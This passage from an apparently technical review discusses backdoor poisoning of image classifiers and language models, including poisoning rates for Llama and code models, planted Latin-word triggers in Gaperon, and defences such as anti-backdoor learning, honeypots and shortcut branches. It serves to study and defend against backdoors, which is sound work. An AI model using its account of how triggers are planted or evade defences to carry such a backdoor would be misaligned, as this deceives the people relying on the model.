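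*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* comes closer to testing how earlier clean training affects a backdoor. In its fine-tuning runs with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the poisoned examples all came either at the beginning or at the end. Twenty poisoned examples were enough for the attack to work at the beginning but not at the end. The attack still worked at the end with enough poisoned examples, but it needed more of them after 10,000 clean examples than after 1,000. Training on clean data therefore made the backdoor harder to add, which supports the idea that a model that has already learned the clean task resists a weak trigger.

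These runs vary when poisoned data is introduced, so they do not show whether a model trained on mixed data learns the trigger or the clean task first. The language model also differed from Zhang and colleagues' image network, which kept its backdoor through 100 epochs of clean training. In the language model, clean fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate to almost zero after 100,000 examples.

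Clean examples that come mixed with the poisoned ones can even help a model learn a backdoor, as Clarke and colleagues found. Nor does a better grasp of the clean task protect a model in the long run. When Yang and colleagues put a single tag into 1% of the Lyra descriptions, the final attack success rate rose in step with how well each model did the task when fine-tuned on clean data:

| Model | Clean BLEU without poison | Attack success with 1% poison |
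|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 60.6 | 1% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 63.0 | 2% |
| CodeGen | 73.9 | 45% |
| CodeT5 | 75.3 | 58% |
| CodeT5p | 76.1 | 62% |

The models also differ in size and architecture, so the clean score may not be the cause. But if skill at the clean task held the trigger back, we would expect the opposite trend. Isolating the effect of pretraining would require training a pretrained model and an untrained copy of it on the same poisoned data, then comparing the order in which each learns the trigger and the clean task.

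### Few poisoned examples, long answers and small steps

The amount of poison affects whether the model learns the backdoor. A 1% poisoning rate means 16 examples in Lyra and 500 in CIFAR-10. On Bugs2Fix, raising the rate from 0.1% to 0.5% (47 to 233 examples) increased CodeT5's attack success rate with the function-name trigger from 0.04% to 99%. Yang and colleagues varied the rate systematically, but their results are for finished models, so they don't show whether a higher rate also makes the model learn the trigger before the clean task. The image experiments suggest that it would.

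When a model is trained to write code, long answers could delay learning of the trigger because most of a poisoned answer is ordinary code. If five of an answer's 60 tokens are malicious and the loss is averaged over all 60, the malicious tokens get only one twelfth of the weight. In an image classifier, the attacker's label is the whole answer, so it gets all of the weight.

Results from CodeBERT give some support to this idea. With a single tag in 1% of the data, the attack success rate was 99% when the model only had to classify technical debt (shortcuts that make software harder to maintain), but 1% when it had to write code for Lyra. However, CodeBERT also had to write code on Bugs2Fix, where 1% poison gave an attack success rate between 91% and 97%. So long answers are not a great obstacle when there are several hundred poisoned examples. These comparisons also mix different datasets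 and triggers, and again they describe only the finished models.

Small learning rates are the least convincing explanation. Yang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005 for all five models in their main experiments. In the linear model of the previous section, halving the learning rate doubles the number of steps needed to learn each feature, so the order stays the same. A small learning rate can keep a model from learning the trigger before training ends, which is how the defence of Zhu and colleagues could work, but it cannot by itself make the model learn the clean task first. Real networks are not linear, however, and large steps may favour some features over others. Testing this would require varying the learning rate and comparing the models at the same clean score instead of after the same number of epochs.

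## How does anti-backdoor learning use the gap, and how well does it work?

Anti-backdoor learning (ABL), a defence by Li and colleagues, lets the network learn the backdoor and then removes it. Early in training, it isolates a small set of images with the lowest loss, which should mostly be poisoned, and then uses them to make the network unlearn the trigger.

### A floor under the loss

For the first 20 epochs, ABL changes the loss function. If ℓ is an example's cross-entropy loss, gradient descent minimises

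sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ

where γ is 0.5. The sign is +1 when the loss is above γ and −1 when it is below. Take an image with a loss of 0.9, which means the network gives its label a probability of 0.41. The sign is +1, so training lowers the loss as usual. For an image with a loss of 0.3, or a probability of 0.74, the sign is −1. Training then minimises −ℓ, which pushes the loss back up towards 0.5. Li and colleagues call this *local gradient ascent*.

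At the end of epoch 20, ABL isolates the 1% of training images with the lowest loss, which is 500 images on CIFAR-10. Only 130 of these were poisoned in the BadNets test described earlier, in which Li and colleagues trained without the floor, but all 500 were poisoned when they trained with it.

| Dataset | Poisoned share of isolated images, no floor | With floor |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 26% | 100% |
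| GTSRB | 89% | 100% |
| ImageNet subset | 21% | 100% |

The floor keeps the clean images from catching up with the poisoned ones by epoch 20. Floors of 1.0 and 1.5 also gave 100%, though training was less stable at 1.5.

It is less obvious why the floor doesn't hold back the poisoned images too. If it kept every image at a loss of 0.5, poisoned images and easy clean ones would have the same loss. Li and colleagues say only that the poisoned images escape the constraint because their loss falls so fast. Perhaps a step that lowers the loss on some poisoned images lowers it on all of them, so their loss could fall well below 0.5 before the next correction. The result would be easier to explain if the floor applied to the average loss of each batch. If a tenth of the batch is poisoned and has zero loss, the batch averages 0.5 when the clean images average about 0.56, so the poisoned images could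 stay at zero.

*Flooding*, an older method for reducing overfitting, minimises |ℓ − *b*| + *b*. With *b* = 0.5, its gradient is identical to that of local gradient ascent, and it worked about as well in Li and colleagues' tests. They report that their own version did slightly better against the Blend and Dynamic attacks, but since the gradients are identical, the difference must come from chance or implementation.

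Li and colleagues rejected the simpler option of filtering out low-loss images at around epoch 5, partly because some poisoned images would remain in the training set. But ABL itself leaves nine tenths of the poisoned images in the set when the poisoning rate is 10%. The comparison above covers only epoch 20, so isolating earlier might have worked without a floor. The floor does allow flexible timing, since isolating at epoch 10, 20, 30 or 40 gave final attack success rates between 1% and 4% for BadNets and between 18% and 25% for Dynamic.

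### Unlearning the trigger

After the isolation, ABL minimises

average loss on the other 99% − average loss on the isolated 1%

which raises the loss on the isolated images. According to the formula that Li and colleagues give for the whole method, this second stage runs from epoch 20 to the end. Their experiments followed a different schedule:

1. For 20 epochs, they trained with the floor and then isolated 1% of the images.
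2. For 60 epochs, they trained normally on the full dataset, including the isolated images, to recover clean accuracy.
3. For the last 20 epochs, they unlearned the isolated images at a learning rate of 0.0001, a thousandth of the initial rate.

In the second stage the network trains on all the poisoned images without protection, so it presumably still has a working backdoor at epoch 80. The third stage, unlearning, probably used only the isolated images, because it was too short for even one pass over the other 49,500. In *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023) timed ABL on CIFAR-10 at 740 seconds for the first stage and 10 seconds for the unlearning.

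A few hundred images can be enough because the poisoned images share a trigger and a target class. Raising the loss on 500 of them weakens the link between the patch and "airplane" for every image with the patch. The gradient alignment that helps a network learn a trigger quickly also helps it unlearn the trigger.

Li and colleagues compared this with ten other ways of using the isolated images, again with BadNets at 10%. They isolated either 20% of the training set or 1%. Some of the attack success rates were:

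| Method | 20% isolated | 1% isolated |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the labels of the isolated images | 30% | 100% |
| Relabel them with a model trained on the rest | 21% | 100% |
| Fine-tune the whole network on the rest | 99% | 100% |
| Retrain from scratch on the rest | 11% | 100% |
| ABL | 3% | 3% |

Retraining without the isolated 1% fails because 4,500 poisoned images remain, far more than BadNets needs. Finding 500 poisoned images with perfect precision therefore helps little if the defender can only delete them. The two ABL entries match to two decimal places, including in clean accuracy, so the 20% entry probably comes from the 1% run. Isolating more images makes ABL less accurate on clean data because it then unlearns clean images too.

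Unlearning by gradient ascent doesn't depend on learning speed. In a separate test, Li and colleagues took backdoored models that were already trained and reconstructed the trigger with Neural Cleanse, an existing method. They then unlearned the reconstructed trigger using 500 clean images, which cut the attack success rate to 0.1% for BadNets and 1.2% for Blend. A low final attack success rate is therefore weak evidence that the network learned the trigger first, and the precision of the isolated set is better evidence.

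### Results in 2021

Averaged over all the attacks on each dataset, Li and colleagues report:

| Dataset | Number of attacks | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, ABL | Clean accuracy, undefended | Clean accuracy, ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 97.73% | 7.69% | 83.55% | 84.76% |
| GTSRB | 5 | 99.38% | 7.27% | 96.80% | 95.25% |
| ImageNet subset | 4 | 99.63% | 6.00% | 85.53% | 86.87% |

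The best of three rival defences, which repairs a finished model using clean data, left an average attack success rate of 20.40% on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues used data augmentation, which usually raises accuracy, in the 60 middle epochs of ABL but not when training the undefended networks. The gain in clean accuracy on two of the datasets is therefore not good evidence that ABL improves a network.

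On CIFAR-10, ABL was weakest against the composite attack, which still succeeded 30% of the time, followed by Dynamic at 18% and Blend at 16%. Blend had the highest remaining success rate on the other two datasets, at 25% on GTSRB and 21% on the ImageNet subset. Li and colleagues suspect that Blend is hard to isolate and unlearn because its overlay mixes with the background and resembles patterns in clean images. They say the same of SIG, but ABL reduced SIG's success rate to 0.09% on CIFAR-10. Unlearning a reconstructed trigger worked well against Blend, so isolation may be the harder step.

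These results do not fit Li and colleagues' claim that stronger attacks are easier to detect or disrupt. Blend and Dynamic were among the triggers whose poisoned loss reached zero within two epochs. The three slow triggers were SIG, FC and LBA, and ABL reduced the attack success rate of each to below 0.1%. At least among these attacks, ABL did not work better against triggers that the network learned faster.

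Li and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate on CIFAR-10 while still isolating only 500 images. That is as many images as the attacker poisoned at a rate of 1%, but only 1.4% of the poisoned images at a rate of 70%. The attack success rates after ABL were:

| Poisoning rate | BadNets | Trojan | Blend | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 3% | 9% | 13% |
| 10% | 3% | 4% | 16% | 18% |
| 50% | 5% | 16% | 27% | 26% |
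| 70% | 5% | 29% | 62% | 69% |

At a 50% poisoning rate, clean accuracy was 61% to 71%, which is 2 to 5 percentage points lower than without the defence. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ABL fails at 70%, but argue that nobody should train on such a dataset.

ABL also slightly lowers accuracy when the data isn't poisoned, which matters to a defender who doesn't know whether it is. ABL always isolates 1% of the images, so on clean data it unlearns 1% of the clean examples. Li and colleagues measured drops in accuracy from 89.1% to 88.4% on CIFAR-10, from 97.9% to 96.4% on GTSRB and from 89.9% to 88.3% on the ImageNet subset.

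### What other groups found

Later tests of ABL found a much larger loss of accuracy on clean data. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same type of network as Li and colleagues, and ABL lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 from 91% to 70%. The paper's only explanation is that ABL treats part of a clean dataset as poisoned. If the isolated images came mostly from one or two classes, unlearning them could make the network stop predicting those classes. Losing two of the ten classes would lower accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

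On GTSRB, ABL left Zhu and colleagues with an average attack success rate of 52% over seven attacks. Only three of these attacks were also in Li and colleagues' tests on that dataset, and all three did better against ABL than before:

| Attack on GTSRB | Li and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.03% | 6% |
| Blend | 25% | 40% |
| SIG | 5% | 100% |

Gao and colleagues obtained much better results, with attack success rates of at most 5.1% in six attacks on CIFAR-10. But they searched for the best ABL settings for each attack, which a real defender couldn't do without knowing the trigger. Even then, clean accuracy fell from about 94% to 84% under WaNet and to 83% under an attack that uses reflections as triggers. They attributed the drop to clean images among those ABL had isolated.

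Wu and colleagues found that ABL was not very sensitive to its settings, but they varied only one setting and tested only BadNets and Blend. Tuning may matter more for triggers that are harder to isolate. Isolation failed completely in their test of the label-consistent attack at a 5% poisoning rate. None of the 500 isolated images was poisoned, so unlearning them could not remove the backdoor.

### Learning the features without labels

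Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, took the opposite approach and tried to stop the network from learning the trigger in the first place. They argue that ordinary training creates backdoors because the labels shape the network's internal features, which lets it group all triggered images together. Their defence has three stages:

1. The network learns features from the images alone, without labels, by *self-supervised learning*. It learns to give similar outputs for differently cropped and recoloured versions of the same picture.
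2. With these features frozen, the final layers learn to predict the labels. The half of the training set with the lowest loss counts as trustworthy.
3. The whole network trains further on the trustworthy images with their labels and on the rest without theirs.

Low loss is a sign of clean data here, whereas in ABL it is a sign of poison. After self-supervised learning, the network represents a frog with a patch much like any other frog, so the label "airplane" doesn't match and the image has a high loss.

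On CIFAR-10, this reduced the attack success rate to between 0.4% and 1.7% for BadNets, Blend and WaNet, and clean accuracy was 2 to 3 percentage points lower than in an undefended network. For the label-consistent attack, the success rate was at most 0.34%.

One of Huang and colleagues' control experiments comes close to a causal test. They replaced the self-supervised features with features from ordinary supervised training and kept the other steps:

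| Attack success on CIFAR-10 | BadNets | Blend | Label-consistent | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full defence | 0.96% | 1.73% | 0.34% | 0.39% |
| With supervised features | 100% | 99.93% | 98.50% | 98.40% |

So whether a backdoor formed depended on how the network had learned its features. However, the experiment changes more than the use of labels. Self-supervised learning also involves strong augmentation, which Huang and colleagues say damages the triggers. And once supervised training has created a backdoor, poisoned images have a low loss, so the second stage probably selects them as trustworthy and the third stage reinforces the backdoor. The results support the idea that labels make a trigger easy to learn, but they don't isolate the effect of learning speed.

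Self-supervised features do not always hide the trigger either. When Gao and colleagues retested the defence, the dynamic attack of Nguyen and Tran succeeded 100% of the time on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and Blend succeeded almost every time on GTSRB and an ImageNet subset. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the second stage, in which the final layers train on all the poisoned labels. That stage can create a backdoor only if the frozen features already contain enough information about the trigger.

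### Measuring learning speed directly

Gao and colleagues' own defence, *adaptive splitting*, measures how quickly each image's loss falls. It needs ten trusted images per class to start. For 60 epochs, it gradually adds the images with the lowest loss in each class to this trusted set and uses all other images without their labels. For the next 30 epochs, the trusted set includes the half of the training data with the lowest loss.

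By then the network has learned most of the clean task but not the backdoor. The poisoned images and the hardest clean images both still have a high loss, so loss alone doesn't distinguish them. Gao and colleagues make a copy of the network and train its last three layers for one epoch on the whole dataset, with all labels. In their example with BadNets, the loss on the poisoned images fell to zero, while the loss on hard clean images fell much less. The images whose loss fell least join the trusted set. They then discard the copy and repeat the procedure at every remaining epoch.

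This is a fairer comparison than Li and colleagues' training curves, which compare poisoned images with a mixture of easy and hard clean ones. Here both groups start with a similarly high loss. The network still learns the poisoned images faster, probably because they share one rule, unlike the hard clean images. The result also shows that a network that has already learned most of the clean task can still learn a trigger within an epoch, unlike some of the fine-tuned language models.

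It remains an observation about speed and does not show what would happen if the trigger were slower. Still, the measurement is useful in practice. When Gao and colleagues left out this last stage, clean accuracy was only about 80%, because the trusted set lacked the hard clean images. They also compared the three defences on six attacks on CIFAR-10:

| | ABL | Decoupled training | Adaptive splitting |
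|---|---|---|---|
| Average attack success | 2.1% | 17.0% | 1.1% |
| Highest attack success | 5.1% | 100% | 1.7% |
| Average clean accuracy | 88.7% | 91.5% | 93.3% |
| Training time | 3,200 s | 45,850 s | 9,990 s |

The time for ABL does not include the search for the best settings. Adaptive splitting depends on the trusted images being clean. It still worked with up to three poisoned images among the 100, but with four, Blend and the label-consistent attack succeeded about 99% of the time. It also failed in some of Zhu and colleagues' tests, where two newer clean-label attacks, Narcissus and PCBA, each succeeded 92% of the time on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18.

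### Traps for the trigger in language models

Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Trap*, adapted the idea to pretrained language models, where the trigger is not always the first thing the model learns. They assume that the trigger is easy to learn from the lower layers, which mostly represent words and phrases. This information should be enough to recognise a trigger but not to understand a text.

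To test this, they poisoned 5% of SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. They froze RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, and trained small classifiers on the output of different layers. The trigger was either the meaningless word "bb" or a biblical style of writing. When the trigger was "bb", classifiers on layers 1 and 4 fitted the poisoned examples within 300 steps, while the loss on clean examples was still much higher.

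The defence adds such a classifier, the *honeypot*, to the first layer and trains it alongside the main model. Its loss function is

(1 − *p*^*q*) / *q*

where *p* is the probability of the given label and *q* is 0.5. The gradient equals the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by √*p*, so the honeypot learns most from examples it already finds easy. For each example, the defence divides the honeypot's loss by a recent average of the main model's loss. If the ratio is below 0.1, the main model ignores the example. With a honeypot loss of 0.01 and a main-model loss of 0.7, for instance, the ratio is 0.014.

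Tang and colleagues compared the honeypot with the method of limiting fine-tuning described in the previous section. Without a defence, all four attacks had a success rate of 100%.

| Trigger | Attack success, limited fine-tuning | Attack success, honeypot |
|---|---|---|
| Word | 16% | 7% |
| Sentence | 52% | 8% |
| Biblical style | 61% | 21% |
| Sentence structure | 59% | 23% |

The honeypot lowered clean accuracy by at most about two percentage points. Lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 raised the attack success rate for the word trigger from 7% to 35%. At a threshold of 0.4, clean accuracy fell to 84% because the main model ignored too many clean examples.

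Tang and colleagues also moved the honeypot to other layers. With a word trigger, the attack success rate stayed below 10% for layers 0 to 3 but rose at layers 4 to 6, which give the honeypot more information about the clean task. This is expected if the defence depends on the honeypot learning little besides the trigger. The result doesn't show that the full model learns the trigger first. A classifier on layer 1 learns mostly the trigger because its input lacks the information needed to learn the clean task quickly.

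### A decoy branch that learns the trigger

Zhu and colleagues published a defence in August 2026 that adds a *shortcut branch* to an image classifier trained from scratch. The branch has a few layers and runs from the input image to the final classifier alongside the main network. It is meant to capture the backdoor, because they assume a simple branch will learn the trigger sooner than a deep one. After training, they remove the branch and, ideally, the backdoor with it.

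In a preliminary test with five attacks, Zhu and colleagues gave the shortcut and the main network equal weight in the final prediction. During the first epochs, the shortcut had a higher attack success rate and a lower clean accuracy than the main network. But besides being shallower, the shortcut had an attention mechanism that emphasises certain parts of the image, which they included to help it find the trigger.

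The shortcut's early lead does not protect the main network on its own. When Zhu and colleagues trained without further measures and then removed the shortcut, the BadNets attack still succeeded 99.9% of the time, and the average success rate across five attacks was 91%. They acknowledge that the shortcut's advantage is temporary because the main network eventually learns the trigger too.

Part of the reason may be how the defence combines the two predictions. It gives more weight to the less certain branch, so that the main network can learn clean images the shortcut has already learned. Suppose the shortcut gives the attacker's label a probability of 0.99, while the main network still gives each of ten classes 0.1. The shortcut then gets about 3% of the weight, and the combined probability is about 0.13, a loss of 2.0. Training therefore still pushes the main network strongly to learn the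 trigger. If the control run used these weights, as seems likely, it was not a fair test of whether a fast learner can stop a slower one from learning a trigger.

The full defence adds four terms to the loss function that push the two branches towards different features and different predictions. They also keep the shortcut developing as it did early in training, so each branch keeps its initial role. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the average attack success rate over ten attacks fell from 95% to 0.4%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.5% to 93.4%. On clean data with the smaller WideResNet, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, compared with 21 points for ABL.

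The size of the shortcut hardly matters for simple triggers but is critical for others:

| Attack success after removing the shortcut | One block | Two blocks | Three blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| WaNet | 82% | 1% | 80% |
| Dynamic | 86% | 1% | 65% |

Zhu and colleagues explain that a shortcut with one block is too weak to capture the complex triggers, while one with three blocks learns them quickly but becomes so confident that the weighting passes the poisoned images to the main network. The second failure shows that the main network can learn the trigger even when the shortcut learns it quickly. The number of blocks is also hard for a defender to choose, because nobody can measure the attack success rate for an unknown trigger. Zhu and colleagues set it by a rule based on the main network's architecture, which gives two blocks here.

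They also tried to reverse the order of learning by designing triggers that were hard for the shortcut to learn. This worked in the network they used to design the triggers, where the attack success rate was 56% for the shortcut and 99.8% for the main branch. But in a newly trained network with the defence, the shortcut again learned the poisoned images first, and the final attack success rate was 0.01%. The experiment therefore did not test whether the defence would fail against a trigger that the shortcut learns late.

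## Can fast learning tell a trigger from an honest feature?

Anti-backdoor learning treats images as suspicious if the network fits them early, but a network can fit clean images early too. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues more generally that nobody can distinguish a trigger from a naturally occurring feature without assumptions about the data or the attack.

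### Hats, tennis balls and antlers

Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged. Cats in hats are unusual but plausible, and "cat" is the correct label. A network trained on these pictures was more likely to predict "cat" when a picture from another class contained a hat. If a photographer had taken the same pictures, the dataset would be identical but there would be no attacker. A detection algorithm that uses only the dataset must give the same answer in both cases.

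Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to change the training data. Adding a small tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball", and adding antlers to CIFAR-10 pictures makes "deer" more likely.

Classical methods for finding tampered data assume that the honest data has a known shape, such as a bell curve, but nobody has a comparable description of natural images. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every backdoor defence relies on some other assumption, for example that the trigger is small or that poisoned images form a separate cluster inside the network. Anti-backdoor learning assumes that the network fits the poisoned images more easily than any honest group of images.

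Such an assumption can still be reasonable. If a picture of a frog with a patch is labeled "airplane", a person can see that the label is wrong. That knowledge comes from outside the dataset, so the argument doesn't rule it out.

### The strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. A feature φ is any yes-or-no property of an image, such as having cat ears. To define its strength, imagine training many networks on random subsets of the data. Let *g*(*k*) be their average performance on images with the feature, when the subset contains exactly *k* other images that have it. Performance here means how strongly the network prefers the given label, which for a poisoned image is the attacker's. The strength is the gain from one more example:

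*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*)

This is close to the third meaning of "faster", which counts examples and not training time.

Khaddaj and colleagues formally assume that a trigger carried by *p* images is stronger than any other feature that appears in *p* images. They compare strengths at a single point, *k* = α*p*, where α is the share of the data in each subset. They reason that performance on triggered images is poor without poison and good with it, so it must rise steeply somewhere in between. And if an honest feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, so a defence would have no reason to flag the attacker's trigger instead.

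But the output can rise steeply at some point without doing so at α*p*. In one experiment with 2,500 poisoned images, subsets with half the data contained about 1,250 of them, and adding more no longer changed the output. The measured strength was therefore close to zero, probably because the networks had already learned the trigger fully. When the subsets held 30% of the data, the trigger was again the strongest feature. A defender would have to choose the subset size without knowing how many images are poisoned.

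To find a trigger nobody has identified, Khaddaj and colleagues estimate how much each training image improves performance on every other one. They trained 100,000 small networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10 for each experiment and fitted a linear approximation:

performance on image *z* ≈ sum of the weights *w*(*z*, *i*) over all images *i* in the subset

Poisoned images should help one another far more than clean images help them. The algorithm therefore looks for the group of images that help one another most. An exact search would take too long, so it starts with a random group and swaps images in and out as long as the total help within the group increases. It repeats this search many times and scores each image by how often it ended up in the final group. The defender then deletes the 10% of images with the highest scores and trains a new network.

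In eight experiments with dirty-label and clean-label attacks, undefended networks classified between 11% and 76% of triggered test images correctly. After the defence, the figure was 83% to 85% in every experiment. Clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Some loss is unsurprising, because the defence deletes 5,000 images, and at least 4,250 of those are clean when 750 are poisoned. A rival method based on a different assumption did slightly better on both measures in six of the experiments, but in one clean-label attack it classified only 71% of triggered images correctly, compared with 85% for this defence. The strongest-feature assumption is therefore useful, but it is not the only one that works.

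### The same loss curves without an attacker

Khaddaj and colleagues give a rare dog breed as an example of a strong honest feature, because one more picture of it quickly improves recognition of that breed. Their method therefore risks flagging honest pictures of rare breeds. Early loss would probably not flag these pictures, since networks tend to learn rare features late, but it is more likely to flag typical images, such as an airplane against a plain blue sky.

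In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) found loss curves much like those of Li and colleagues in data without a backdoor. They coloured correctly labelled MNIST digits so that most examples of each digit had the same colour. The loss on these examples quickly fell to zero. The loss on digits in an unexpected colour rose at first, and began to fall only when the other loss was almost zero.

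When 99% of the training digits had the expected colour, the network recognised only 50% of digits whose colour was unrelated to the digit, compared with 96% after training on unbiased data. When Nam and colleagues instead trained the network to identify the colour, with the digit as a possible shortcut, the two losses were almost indistinguishable. The gap between the losses therefore depends on whether the shortcut is easier than the task, and it can appear without an attacker.

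Making the network unlearn the images with the lowest loss would mean unlearning correct examples in the case of the coloured digits. Nam and colleagues instead train one network to concentrate on easy examples, using the same loss function as the honeypot defence for language models. They train a second network with more weight on the examples that are hard for the first. With 99.5% of the digits in the expected colour, this raised accuracy from 35% to 63%. Similar tools work on coloured digits and on triggers, which supports the view that networks learn both colour and triggers as features.

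Theoretical results support this. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) proves that early in the training of a two-layer network, a strong enough shortcut separates the examples that follow it from those that don't. The proof depends on the shortcut's size and how common it is, not on whether someone planted it. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that in another two-layer network, an easier shortcut delays learning of the real feature, though the network may learn both at once rather than in separate phases.

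### Chest drains and hospital tags

Medical images contain shortcuts that no researcher designed. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so a drain in an X-ray is a sign of the condition. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, trained a network to detect collapsed lungs in public X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.74 for patients without one, with the same healthy patients in both comparisons. The network therefore worked worse on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

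To find out when the network learned such features, Murali and colleagues measured *prediction depth*. They applied a simple classifier to the output of each layer and recorded the layer after which its answer stopped changing. By the end of the first epoch, many images already had a depth of 4 or 40, and these groups stayed about the same size throughout training. Images with a depth of 88 settled gradually. Heat maps suggested that the early layers responded to drains and other irrelevant marks. This is less direct evidence of early learning than the loss curves for coloured digits, because Murali and colleagues did not track the loss on images with and without drains.

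A hospital tag can also work like a trigger. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, combined X-rays from the NIH, where 1.2% showed pneumonia, and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% did. Ranking patients by hospital alone predicted pneumonia with an AUC of 0.861. A network could identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of X-rays from either place, partly from a metal token that technicians put in the corner of the image. Zech and colleagues did not measure how early a network learns to identify the hospital, but a fixed token in a corner closely resembles a BadNets patch.

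Covering the token would not stop the network from identifying the hospital. On average, 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH X-ray were each enough to do so with at least 95% confidence. A defender who looks for a small patch would miss most of this information.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

Some researchers call a feature of this kind a *natural trojan* if an attacker can use it as a trigger against a network trained on clean data. *Training with More Confidence* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2022) introduces NONE, a training method designed to remove both natural and planted trojans.

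A fixed patch gives certain pixels the same values in every triggered image, so all these images lie on a flat slice of the space of possible images. Wang and colleagues argue that a network assigns the whole slice to one class when some of its neurons behave almost linearly. Their method, NONE, looks for such neurons during training, deletes images that produce unusual values in them, resets the neurons and continues training.

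Against planted backdoors, it cut the average attack success rate from 93% to 2%, usually at little cost to accuracy. Natural trojans were harder to remove:

| Data and network | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, NONE | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, NONE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, NiN | 88% | 34% | 91.0% | 86.9% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 72% | 37% | 90.8% | 81.8% |
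| TrojAI, VGG11 | 72% | 57% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| TrojAI, ResNet18 | 54% | 35% | 99.9% | 98.1% |

The nine-point loss of accuracy for VGG16 is uncertain, because Wang and colleagues also report 89.6% for this network after using NONE on unpoisoned CIFAR-10. The success rates are averages over triggers that cover 2% to 12% of the image. A larger trigger might show a recognisable part of an object, and the network's answer would then be partly right.

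These results fit the idea that natural trojans are part of what the network has legitimately learned. Antlers are good evidence that an image shows a deer, so a network that doesn't use them will recognise fewer deer. Wang and colleagues say that anti-backdoor learning cannot remove natural trojans. They did not include it in this comparison, but the claim is plausible because networks learn about antlers from ordinary pictures of deer.

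### Does a defender need the distinction?

One could reply to Khaddaj and colleagues that a feature's origin doesn't matter. A network that changes its answer because of a tennis ball is vulnerable, whoever put the ball in the picture. A defender could therefore remove every feature that is too strong.

This works if the network can do the task without the feature. The easiest case is a dirty-label trigger, since its examples have wrong labels and the clean images teach the task. The hospital tag is another case. When Zech and colleagues gave both hospitals the same pneumonia rate, the network's AUC on their X-rays was 0.739, compared with 0.899 when nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai. But on X-rays from Indiana, the balanced network scored 0.732 and the other 0.641. The other network's higher score at the original hospitals had come largely from recognising the hospital. The Indiana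 figures are imprecise because only 39 of its patients had pneumonia, but they suggest that removing a shortcut can lower a network's score on the original hospitals' X-rays without making it worse at detecting pneumonia.

In other cases the loss is real. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, give a small example. Suppose the correct answer is *y* = 2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂, and a shortcut feature is *s* = *z*₁ + α*z*₂ (α is now just a number). The only training example has *z*₁ = 1 and *z*₂ = 0, so *s* = 1 and *y* = 2. Among all the models that fit this example, training picks the one with the smallest weights:

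- Without the shortcut, the model learns *y* = 2*z*₁ and ignores *z*₂.
- With the shortcut, it learns *y* = *z*₁ + *s*, which equals 2*z*₁ + α*z*₂.

The shortcut makes the model exactly right if α = 2, but worse than a model that ignores *z*₂ if α = −2. Whether removing the shortcut helps or harms therefore depends on how the shortcut relates to parts of the task that the training data does not cover. With more features, the same removal can help one group of people and harm another.

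Khani and Liang found such differences in neural networks too. In their experiments with photographs of celebrities, online comments and altered MNIST digits, removing a shortcut lowered average accuracy, but the effect on individual groups ranged from a gain of about 30% to a loss of about 7%. Removing one shortcut could also make a network rely more on another. When a network predicted whether a celebrity wore lipstick, removing hair colour made it more sensitive to earrings.

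Deleting images is cruder than removing a feature because it also removes everything else in those images. Suppose 500 of CIFAR-10's training images showed seaplanes, and a defence deleted all of them. If 1% of the test images also showed seaplanes, overall accuracy would fall by at most one percentage point, even if the network got every seaplane wrong. Average accuracy on clean data can therefore fall only slightly when the network fails on a whole group. Khaddaj and colleagues note that many features a network needs are present in only a few examples.

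A defender can reduce this risk by looking at the flagged images before deleting them. A person would quickly notice a repeated patch or a frog labelled "airplane", and could keep the seaplanes. But inspection would not settle the case of the cats in hats.

### Planted triggers inside language models

If a trigger is a feature like any other, a network should process it much as it processes honest features. Two studies from 2026 tested this in Gaperon, a family of language models whose developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining. One sequence of three Latin words makes the models switch from English to French, and another makes them switch to German.

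In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied *attention heads*, the parts of a model that carry information from one word to another. They gave the model an English text with a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output for the real trigger, and measured how much more likely a French continuation became. They then repeated the test without triggers, comparing English texts with French ones. From these tests, they identified the ten heads that mattered most for the trigger and the ten that mattered most for ordinary French.

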